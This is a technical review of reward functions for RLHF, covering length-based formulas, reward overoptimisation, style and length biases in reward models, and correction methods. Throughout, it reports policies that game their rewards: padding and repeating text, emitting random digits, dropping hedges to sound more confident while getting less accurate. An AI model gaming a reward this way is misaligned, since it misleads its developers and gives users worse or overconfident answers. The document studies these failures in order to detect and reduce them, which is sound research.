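The policies were language models with 7 billion parameters. Kim and Seo trained them with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on two sets of prompts, one from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness conversations and one from AlpacaFarm. Every 500 steps, they scored each policy's replies to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with both the formula and the gold model.

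With length alone as the reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the length score kept rising. Adding the distinctness factor made the fall much smaller. With relevance also in the product, the gold score mostly kept rising, and with the full formula it rose almost throughout. Relevance alone failed in much the same way as length alone.

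The table gives results for the Anthropic prompts. The second column is the rank correlation between the formula's score and the gold score over a run, where 1 means the two always moved in the same direction. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's reply to the reply from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Reward used in training | Correlation with gold | Win rate | Average tokens | Repetition |
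|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 15.9% | 126 | 0.05 |
| Length | −0.66 | 16.9% | 351 | 0.32 |
| Length × distinctness | 0.05 | 20.3% | 285 | 0.17 |
| Length × distinctness × relevance | 0.86 | 23.2% | 305 | 0.13 |
| Full formula | 0.99 | 23.4% | 243 | 0.09 |
| OpenAssistant (learned) | – | 19.1% | 186 | 0.10 |
| SteamSHP-XL (learned) | – | 19.6% | 154 | 0.10 |
| UltraRM-13B (learned) | – | 28.0% | 213 | 0.11 |
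| Starling-RM-34B (learned, the gold model) | – | 29.1% | 220 | 0.08 |

Each correlation is based on about ten measurements, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.99 means little, but the change of sign between the first formula and the last is meaningful. With 805 prompts, the one-point gain from length alone could be due to chance, while the full formula's 7.5-point gain is larger than chance would explain. The full formula beat the two weaker learned models and fell well short of the two stronger ones.

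The last column measures repeated four-word sequences. When asked why turkey became the food of Thanksgiving, the policy trained on length generated a statement that it didn't know, repeated the question, answered it, and then generated one paragraph twice.

The results with the AlpacaFarm prompts were less clear. In this setting, Kim and Seo also ran Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a benchmark of 119 language tasks, many of which require short answers in a set format. It scores replies by ROUGE-L against a reference.

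| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length × distinctness | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length × distinctness × relevance | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full formula | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Full formula, question types assigned at random | 34.8% | 28.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 44.0% | 17.3 |

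The product of length and distinctness had a win rate within three points of the gold model's and higher than the full formula's, even though it ignores the question. However, the policy trained on the gold model lost half of its SuperNI score, and the one trained on length lost almost four-fifths.

Some of that loss arises because ROUGE-L penalizes extra words. If the reference has five words and a reply contains them in order followed by 95 others, recall is 1 but precision is 0.05, and the score is about 0.10. A reply can therefore contain the correct answer but score low. This is still a failure on a task that asks for a short answer, but a milder one than forgetting how to do the task. The full formula also had an advantage here, because its branch for closed questions rewards similarity to reference answers, which is what SuperNI measures.

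In the random-label row, wrong labels lower the SuperNI score by 6.5 points, which suggests that the branching matters. An example shows why. Asked for three antonyms of "laureating", the policy trained with the full formula gave "denigrating, disparaging, belittling". The policy trained on the three-part product gave a longer list that included "Decorating", "Dignifying" and "Honoring", which are closer to synonyms.

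### Why the correlation breaks under optimisation

Longer replies from a supervised model tend to be better, so length looks like a sensible reward. A toy model shows how length can track quality almost perfectly among these replies but become useless for predicting it once a model is trained to maximize length. Let $u$ be the length in hundreds of words, let the reward be $u$, and suppose that true quality is $4u - u^2$.

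| Words | Length reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

If the supervised model writes replies of 50, 100 and 150 words, the correlation between reward and quality over its outputs is 0.99, so checking the reward on those outputs would give good reason to trust it. Training then pushes the policy past 200 words, where quality peaks, because the reward keeps rising at the same rate. At 300 words the replies are no better than at 100, and at 400 they are worse than anything the supervised model wrote. A learned reward model that had seen only the first three rows would probably make the same mistake, since its data would not show quality falling at greater lengths. Gao and colleagues think failures outside the range of the training data cause most of the fall in their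 gold curves, and they use answer length as their example.

A correlation can also fail within the familiar range. A person who writes 150 words instead of 100 usually has more to say, and the extra content makes the reply better. A policy rewarded for length can add 50 empty words, producing a reply of ordinary length that is worse than the table predicts. In an extreme case, the policy in Mukherjee's 20-character run produced random digits, which kept the character count down without summarising anything.

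Plain noise has a weaker effect. Suppose a reward equals true quality plus an unrelated error, both bell-shaped and equally variable. An output that scores 4 points above average will typically be only about 2 points above average in quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. The reward therefore overstates progress, but quality still rises with it. Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall in the gold score that this kind of noise can't be the full explanation.

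*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as the supervised model. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy results in a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The definition covers both formulas and learned models. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of the cars and the true aim is a short total commute. Higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes when people drive normally, and a designer who picks speed as the reward is imagining normal driving.

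Under this definition, whether Kim and Seo's length-trained policies hacked their reward depends on which measure we treat as the true reward. They didn't if we use AlpacaEval win rate, since they ended up about level with the supervised model, but they clearly did if we use SuperNI score.

The other factors in the formula each block one easy way of adding words, namely repetition, digression, and padding on questions with short answers. They do not block fluent, relevant nonsense. The policy trained on the full formula generated the claim that turkeys "are believed to have migrated to the New World in great numbers", although the birds are native to the Americas. Some learned reward models fail to block worse answers. When asked how to learn a language in an hour a day, the UltraRM policy produced advice to use a "Method of Feigned Passivity", which involves pretending to have forgotten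 what one has learned.

### Why the two length studies disagree

Kim and Seo say their result is contrary to that of Singhal and colleagues, who found that policies trained on length alone did about as well as policies trained on learned rewards. The two experiments differed in almost every setting that affects how much a policy can lengthen its outputs.

| | Singhal and colleagues | Kim and Seo |
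|---|---|---|
| Length reward | Highest at a target of 120 to 250 tokens | Words divided by 100, with no maximum |
| Output limit in training | 156 or 256 tokens | 512 or 768 tokens |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 at first, then adjusted automatically |
| Training steps | 150 to 200, at most 400 | Up to 5,000 |
| Main judge | Twelve simulated annotators | A reward model with 34 billion parameters |

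The target probably matters most. An output of 351 tokens, the average for Kim and Seo's length-trained policy, would score −0.25 under Singhal and colleagues' formula, which has a target of 156. Dividing its word count by 100 instead gives a score of roughly 2.6, if a token averages three-quarters of a word. In terms of the toy table, Singhal and colleagues set their target close to the best length and didn't reward going past it. The output limit would have prevented much overshoot even without the target.

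Kim and Seo attribute the difference to the number of steps, which fits their curve, since the gold score was still rising at step 400. But the step counts exaggerate the gap in training length. Singhal and colleagues used 64 outputs per step, or 12,800 in a run of 200 steps. Judging by their settings, Kim and Seo probably used between 8 and 32 outputs per step, so their gold score would have started to fall somewhere between 8,000 and 48,000 outputs. The shorter runs may have ended shortly before an unlimited length reward would have started to do harm.

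Kim and Seo's policy could keep gaining reward from longer outputs, even though its KL penalty weight was five times as large at the start, because their reward had no ceiling. Every extra 100 words added 1 to the score, enough to offset the penalty for an additional KL divergence of 5. A policy with a target gains no further reward once it reaches the target. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup a KL penalty acted like stopping early, so the penalty and the step count both partly control how far the policy moves from where it began. The farther it can move, the more the reward's flaws matter. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exponential increase in the loss from using an imperfect proxy as the penalty weakens.

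The choice of judge matters too. Kim and Seo came close to replicating the simulated annotators' comparison when they ran Vicuna-Bench, in which GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 80 questions with the supervised model's answers. The length-trained policy won 67.5% of these comparisons, counting ties as half, ahead of the policies trained on SteamSHP-XL (59.4%) and OpenAssistant (61.3%). So the same policy beat the supervised model easily in a direct comparison, gained almost nothing against a third model on AlpacaEval, and was far past its peak according to the gold model.

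The learned rewards in the two studies also differed in quality. OpenAssistant's reward model, which learned partly from the WebGPT comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used, beat length by only about two points on AlpacaEval, while UltraRM and Starling beat length by more than eleven. Length can nearly match a learned reward when the learned reward is weak, the target is sensible and the run is short. Kim and Seo did not try the target formula for 5,000 steps, but it would probably have levelled off near the target rather than collapsed.

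### Whether the final formula is still a statistic

Length times distinctness is clearly a placeholder reward, since a few lines of code can compute it from the reply alone. The full formula is harder to classify because it depends on the question and uses a trained retrieval network, a reference answer for each closed prompt, and a GPT-4 label marking every prompt as open-ended or closed. Kim and Seo checked 100 of these labels by hand and agreed with 83. Some look arbitrary, such as labelling "How can I deodorize clothes without washing them?" open-ended and "How do you heal cuticles?" closed.

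Kim and Seo recommend the formula as a baseline that needs no preference data, because none of its weights are fitted to people's choices between outputs. Human preferences still influenced the results. The supervised model for the Anthropic prompts was trained on 161,000 replies that people had chosen over an alternative. The researchers also picked the features after reading the literature on what sways human raters, and kept adding features until the gold score stopped falling. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the upper limit on the gain is zero with no comparisons, so a formula that beats the supervised model without any has to get its information from somewhere else, in this case from its designers.

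The formula is poor at ranking finished texts. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference comparisons, it picked the better reply 59.5% of the time, against 70.6% for UltraRM and 85.1% for Starling. The version without branching scored 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. But on the AlpacaFarm prompts, the full formula trained a better policy than UltraRM did, by both measures in the table. Kim, Kang and colleagues report a similar mismatch in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, where reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the policies trained with those models. Pairwise accuracy averages over many kinds of pairs, and training a policy may require only a few of those distinctions.

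Kim and Seo studied general helpfulness and make no claim about safety or reasoning. They acknowledge that their gold model may not match human judgement, that about 800 prompts is a small set on which to declare success, and that automatic evaluation by GPT-4 has biases. Because the gold model learned from GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judged the win rates, agreement between the gold model's scores and the win rates is weaker evidence than it looks. The AlpacaEval win rates also had no length correction. When Dubois and colleagues added one, the benchmark's rank correlation with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so the uncorrected figures probably overrate the longest replies.

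The formula did carry over to other starting models. With Vicuna, an open chat model, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5 to 6 points. When Kim and Seo extended those runs to 10,000 steps, the gold score levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger. It fluctuated somewhat but did not collapse as it had when the reward was length alone.

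## Surface features inside learned reward models

Kim and Seo deliberately put length into their formula, while a learned reward model picks it up from preference comparisons because the longer answer wins more often than it loses, as it did in all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. Length is also one of the easiest properties to use, because it works the same way for a question about tax as for one about poetry, whereas judging correctness takes knowledge of each subject. If the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, a model that uses only length lowers its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. This gain is small, but the model can use length on every comparison in the dataset.

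Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer can hold more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both sides. Reward models' scores rise with length when the extra tokens carry real content, and the rise flattens beyond about 100 tokens. But when researchers trained a policy to satisfy a checklist of things an answer should contain, judges without the checklist rated it about one point higher than the original model on a 1-to-7 scale for completeness, but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

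Suppose people care only about new facts, and the answers in a dataset average one new fact per 40 words. A reward model that can measure length but can't recognise facts will be right on average if it gives each word a fortieth of the credit due to a new fact. It will then give 40 words of padding as much credit as a new fact. If a researcher removes all the credit for words, the model will stop rewarding padding, but it will also stop rewarding facts.

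### Benchmarks that set style against substance

A test on ordinary comparisons can fail to reveal a reward model's reliance on style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter reward model that held the top score on RewardBench in December 2025. The model was right on 96.7% of comparisons where the better answer was longer and 95.7% of those where it was shorter, so length seemed to have little effect on its judgments.

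RM-Bench tests for sensitivity to style more directly. It takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and uses a language model to rewrite them so that each comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine pairs. On Easy items the better answer has the more elaborate style, on Normal items the styles match, and on Hard items the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A reward function that always favours elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

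RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, doesn't vary style in this way. Most of its items give the reward model one good answer and three worse ones, on subjects including safety and reasoning. The model gets credit only if the good answer scores highest, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for four reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model in *Patterning in Practice*, and Shinoda and colleagues tested the other three.

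| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Based on Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

All four models score near or below chance on Hard items, including the 70-billion-parameter model that seemed insensitive to length on RewardBench. Converting the accuracies to log-odds gives a rough measure of how much style matters. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the log-odds of a correct choice are 0.88 on Normal items, 1.96 on Easy and −0.31 on Hard, so style adds about 1.1 when it favours the better answer and subtracts about 1.2 when it favours the worse one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the Normal figure is 1.37, and style adds or subtracts about 1.2. This calculation simplifies by treating style as a fixed bonus,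 and the two models were trained on different data, but it suggests that the larger model is better at telling good answers from bad ones and about equally sensitive to formatting and length.

### Padded maths answers

In *One Bias After Another*, a language model with 8 billion parameters attempted each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. Padding doesn't make an answer any more or less correct, so a reward model that ignores it should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

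The table gives the share of questions on which each reward model did so, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
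| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths, so nearly all of its 83.7% score came from padding. Despite its hundreds of millions of weights, it was in effect scoring these answers by length. The developers of the four newer models curated the training comparisons to remove the preference for long answers, and these models often score a wrong answer of ordinary length above a long correct one. Padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points.

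The correction works on the list of numbers that the network computes for each answer just before the scalar head. The researchers averaged the lists for padded answers, averaged those for concise answers, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that separates padded text from concise text. They then removed the part of every answer's list $h$ that lies along it:

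$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If a padded answer's list extends 5 units along $p$, a concise answer's extends 2, and the head subtracts 0.4 points per unit, the padded answer loses 1.2 more points than the concise one. After the correction, both lists extend 0 units along $p$, so this difference disappears. The method needs no retraining, and it removes the effect of length without anyone having to determine whether the model rewards or penalizes it.

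The gap between concise and padded answers shrank to between 3 and 6 points for three of the four newer models, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. With length removed, the older model scored 46.6%, so it had no other basis for scoring these answers.

Results on open-ended prompts were more mixed. Lamparth and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers with and without the correction, using a direction fitted to open-ended prompts. For four of the models, the corrected choice won between 51.5% and 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons. It won only 46.2% for the AllenAI model, whose maths gap had shrunk the most among the newer models.

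*One Bias After Another* also tested hedging, by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually scored the unhedged one higher. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. Removing a direction for hedging nearly eliminated the average penalty.

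The same method did not work well for agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

### Five features a program can count

Shinoda and colleagues searched inside two reward models for features as simple as those in the library examples. For each reply, they counted the characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers (double asterisks), and measured the share of tokens that also occur in the question. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reply `Sure! **Canberra** is the capital.` has 34 characters, no paragraph breaks, one exclamation mark and two bold markers, and shares three words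 with the question.

The main example asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer opens with "Sure!", uses bold phrases and several paragraphs, and attributes the change to a made-up "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a 50.4% preference for the false answer, so a tiny bonus for formatting was enough to decide the ranking.

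To remove such bonuses, the researchers measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with each of the five features across 500 RewardBench items. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity whenever the model scored an answer. Most of these neurons were in the early layers. After this change, FsfairX gave the higher score to the correct answer about leaves.

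The method had little effect on RM-Bench. FsfairX's accuracy on Hard items fell from 49.8% to 49.0%, GRM's rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and the gap between Easy and Hard stayed near 40 points for both. The method avoids trading accuracy on one kind of item for accuracy on another, as Shinoda and colleagues say, but largely because it barely changes how the reward models respond to style. The selected neurons may carry only part of the signal, and the network may recover the rest from others.

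### Taking length out of a finished score

The simplest correction is a hand-written length term. Shinoda and colleagues used

$$r' = r - 0.001 \times \text{characters}$$

so that 1,000 characters cost one point. They compared it with a method that Huang and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2025 conference, *length calibration*. Calibration scores a large set of answers, fits a smooth curve for the typical score at each length and subtracts the curve's value from every score. What remains is how much better or worse an answer is than others of its length. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, as Lamparth and colleagues report, it raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.9 points on average over 33 reward models.

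| FsfairX, RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration lowered the score on Easy by 29 points and raised it on Hard by 30, leaving the average unchanged. It made a reward model that had favoured elaborate answers favour plain ones instead. The penalty caused a smaller shift and gave a slightly better average.

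The overshoot arises partly because the curve is fitted to answers from many prompts, while a policy's answers are compared only with its other answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt. A straight line through all four points, standing in for the smooth curve, still rises by 0.008 per word, because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. After the line is subtracted, the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.8 less than the shorter one. The score gap between the prompts may have been meaningless, since the Bradley–Terry fit leaves a free constant for each prompt.

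Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in five reward models. Across all prompts, calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the correlation's average magnitude rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now gave longer answers lower scores. On maths questions, all five gave longer answers higher scores. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, the calibrated choice won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with the uncalibrated one, and two of the five win rates were significantly below 50%.

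Correcting the scores also had mixed effects on the policies trained with them. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to rank answers from Llama 3 8B, an open model, and trained Llama on the rankings by direct preference optimization. With unchanged scores, the trained policy's AlpacaEval win rate was 49.7%, or 37.8% when controlled for length. The length penalty changed these rates to 46.9% and 44.0%, and calibration changed them to 47.1% and 43.1%. Fixing the neurons raised both rates by less than two percentage points over the unchanged scores. The crude length penalty therefore did best if the judge's preference for longer answers is a bias, and worst if readers share that preference.

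### Reweighting the comparisons

Another approach changes how much each comparison counts during fitting instead of adjusting the scores. Wang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter reward model in the RM-Bench table on 74,508 comparisons. Then they sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones and recorded each set's loss on every training comparison and on the Easy, Normal and Hard items. If the versions that fit a comparison better also do better on Hard items, giving that comparison more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They combined these measurements into one weight per comparison and retrained the model from the start. For the 5% of comparisons that got a negative weight, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

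The method, called *patterning*, raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard items from 42.4% to 56.6% but lowered it on Easy items from 87.6% to 73.6%. The RM-Bench average changed by less than half a point, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points. RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to measure the result, so the Hard gain wasn't measured on unseen items. The method also takes a lot of compute, about 2,000 GPU-hours to calculate the weights.

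The new weights were lower where the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, but the correlation was only −0.23, so word count accounts for about 5% of their variation. To test whether length alone would be enough, Wang and colleagues retrained the model using weights of a similar size computed only from length. This strongly changed the model's response to style, but it reversed the original bias instead of removing it. The retrained model did better on Hard items than on Easy ones, and its RewardBench 2 accuracy fell much further than under patterning. The original model had been 45 points better on Easy items, so the length-only weights must have changed the gap by more than 45 points, compared with 28 for patterning.

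Patterning also made the model worse on RM-Bench safety prompts that deserve a helpful answer rather than a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These comparisons had an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had negative weights, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 and retraining shrank the loss from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on Hard items. A finer target that treated each subject separately kept the safety loss under 2 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

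Length balancing also makes reward models less accurate on prompts where people want the longer answer. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, tested the balancing that Singhal and colleagues had tried, along with a reward model that scores length in a separate head and then discards that head. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer answer. The policy trained on balanced data wrote 125 tokens on average, against 198 for the supervised model, and a GPT-4o judge scored 25% of its comparisons as wins and 45% as losses.

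Bu and colleagues then kept the length head and let the prompt decide how much it counts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{content}}(x,y) + w(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

The network learns $w(x)$ along with the rest, so $w(x)$ can be large for a request to explain something and close to zero for a request for a date. A policy trained on this reward wrote 228 tokens on average, against 261 for the standard policy. It won 37% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 28%. Kim and Seo's split between open-ended and closed questions is a cruder version of the same idea.

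### How removing one feature strengthens another

Suppressing length can also push the policy towards a different surface feature, an effect that Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. It happens because surface features are correlated in the text the policy starts from.

Describe each answer by its length and by how confident it sounds, both in standard deviations from the supervised model's average. Let the reward be $a \times \text{length} + b \times \text{confidence}$, and suppose the supervised model's answers are bell-shaped in both features, with correlation $\rho$ between them. The formula for the ideal policy then moves the two averages by

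$$\Delta_{\text{length}} = \frac{a + \rho b}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}$$

Each feature moves because of both its own weight and the other feature's weight. Language models tend to write more when they are uncertain, since they add qualifications, so this example uses $\rho = -0.5$, with $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | Change in length | Change in confidence |
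|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length term removed | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Length penalised | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The weight on confidence is 1 in every row. The original reward also gave higher scores to longer answers, which contain more hedges, and this limited how confident the policy came to sound. Removing the reward for length doubles the policy's shift towards sounding confident, and replacing it with a length penalty triples the shift.

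A researcher who checked the edited reward on a fixed set of answers would find that length no longer affects the reward and that confidence affects it as much as before, and could reasonably report success. But the effect of training on the edited reward depends on the supervised model. If that model's longer answers sounded more confident ($\rho = 0.5$), removing the length term would lower the drift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even with access to each answer's true quality, because the same edited reward can lead to either one from different starting policies.

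They also ran the experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for 600 steps of GRPO in the TRL library, using Skywork-Llama as the reward model and subtracting a hand-written length term:

$$r' = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

Each setting of $\lambda$ had four runs. The accuracy and confidence figures come from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each question, the policy gave an answer and a probability that it was right.

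| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At $\lambda = 8$, the policy was wrong much more often on the general-knowledge questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused no such change, and the multiple-choice test would not have detected it. The direction of the change agrees with the hedging results in *One Bias After Another*. The reward model scores qualifications low and the penalty lowers the reward for the length they add, so the policy gains reward on both counts by dropping them.

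The harm is clearer than its cause. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, so the four runs varied a lot. Lamparth and colleagues used one policy and one reward model, and did not test whether the reward model's response to confidence caused the change. The penalty at $\lambda = 8$ was also steep, subtracting 2 points from the score for an extra 25 tokens. If the scores were accurate log-odds, those tokens would raise the penalised score only where people favoured the longer answer by more than 7 to 1. At $\lambda = 4$ the changes were small and mostly within the noise.

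In a second case, Miao and colleagues (2025) retried Singhal and colleagues' length penalty with PPO on three newer models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policy still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with an unpenalised policy's.

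Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in reward models. In five, the quality of the policy's outputs fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues ran their own re-tests. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen didn't measure output quality in isolation. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policies sounded.

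### What a count can't detect

The same studies show how much a good learned reward model adds. In the GSM8K test, the concise correct answers were on average a little shorter than the wrong ones, so a preference for longer answers would, if anything, favour the errors. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen identified the correct answer 84.9% of the time. Its scores must have depended on the arithmetic, since the two answers came from the same language model and differed little in length or style.

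A formula also has few surface differences to use on RM-Bench's Normal items, where both answers have the same style, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 79.7% of them right. Skywork-Llama reached 89.4% on RewardBench 2 and led the leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* tested it in early 2026. The older DeBERTa model scored 26.4%, barely above guessing. Lamparth and colleagues had reward models pick from a small language model's 64 attempts at each maths question. Skywork-Qwen's choice was correct 71.9% of the time and DeBERTa's 32.8%. Reward models have therefore become much better at judging content, but some still respond to surface features, though in the opposite direction from before.

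The leading model, Skywork-Llama, also responds to features that nobody would write into a formula. An audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the judgments of a much stronger language model. Ten of the 17 candidate features raised the reward model's scores even though the stronger model judged the answers worse. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The auditors note that a policy trained on the reward model won't necessarily learn to use these features.

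## Tests that tell a placeholder from a learned reward model

Suppose the results of a training run include a curve labelled "reward" that rises for 2,000 steps and a benchmark score that is higher at the end than at the start, but no description of the reward function. The reader wants to know whether the reward had anything to do with human preferences.

Three kinds of reward function could have produced the curve. The first is a character count that gives longer replies higher scores. The second is an untrained scorer, a pretrained language model with a random head, like the dummy in Hugging Face's PPO guide. The third is a fitted reward model, which can have the same architecture and file size as the untrained scorer.

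### Traces that fitting leaves behind

Fitting a reward model takes data and computing time, and both usually leave records. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the summarisation pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues with Pythia models of three sizes. They added a randomly initialised head to each supervised model and fitted it to 92,858 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 62.8% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% for 2.8 billion and 68.9% for 6.9 billion. They used four random seeds and published the checkpoints and logs. A reader who finds a preference dataset, a script that fits a model to it, a held-out accuracy and a saved checkpoint can be fairly sure that the reward was a learned model. A placeholder such as a character count leaves only a few lines of code, usually in the training script.

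The untrained scorer is harder to recognise because, like a learned reward model, it is a large file of weights. The command that starts the run can identify it. Hugging Face's dummy command uses the plain Pythia model as the reward model, while the command for the benchmark run uses a checkpoint trained by Huang and colleagues.

A preference dataset in a run's command is weak evidence that the reward model was learned from preferences. The dummy run's dataset is named after descriptiveness and sentiment, the two styles for which Ziegler and colleagues had people judge stories, so it probably contains human comparisons. But the run uses only the dataset's prompts and never trains the reward model on human choices.

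A logged warning about newly initialised weights is good evidence that the scorer's head is untrained, but an untrained head doesn't always trigger the warning. If someone saves the untrained scorer and loads it again, the file already contains a head, so the software gives no warning. Comparing the weights below the head with those of the public base model is more reliable. If they differ, someone has trained the network on something. If they are identical, either nobody has trained the scorer or somebody has trained only the head, as Böhm and colleagues did with BERT.

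Accuracy on a single batch of validation comparisons can also mislead. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model was right on 50.8% of one batch and 77.1% of another, so a developer who reported only the better batch would make a weak model look strong.

### Changing the prompt, the facts and the order

If the files are missing or the scorer is available only as a service, the reader can still submit a prompt and a reply and look at the score. The text has to be in the format used in fitting. Huang and colleagues' reward models take the score at the end-of-text marker, and fitting trains only that position. In one of their examples, the scores along the reply range from about −7 to 0.24, and the valid score at the marker is 0.65. A reader who leaves out the marker could mistake a fitted model for an untrained one.

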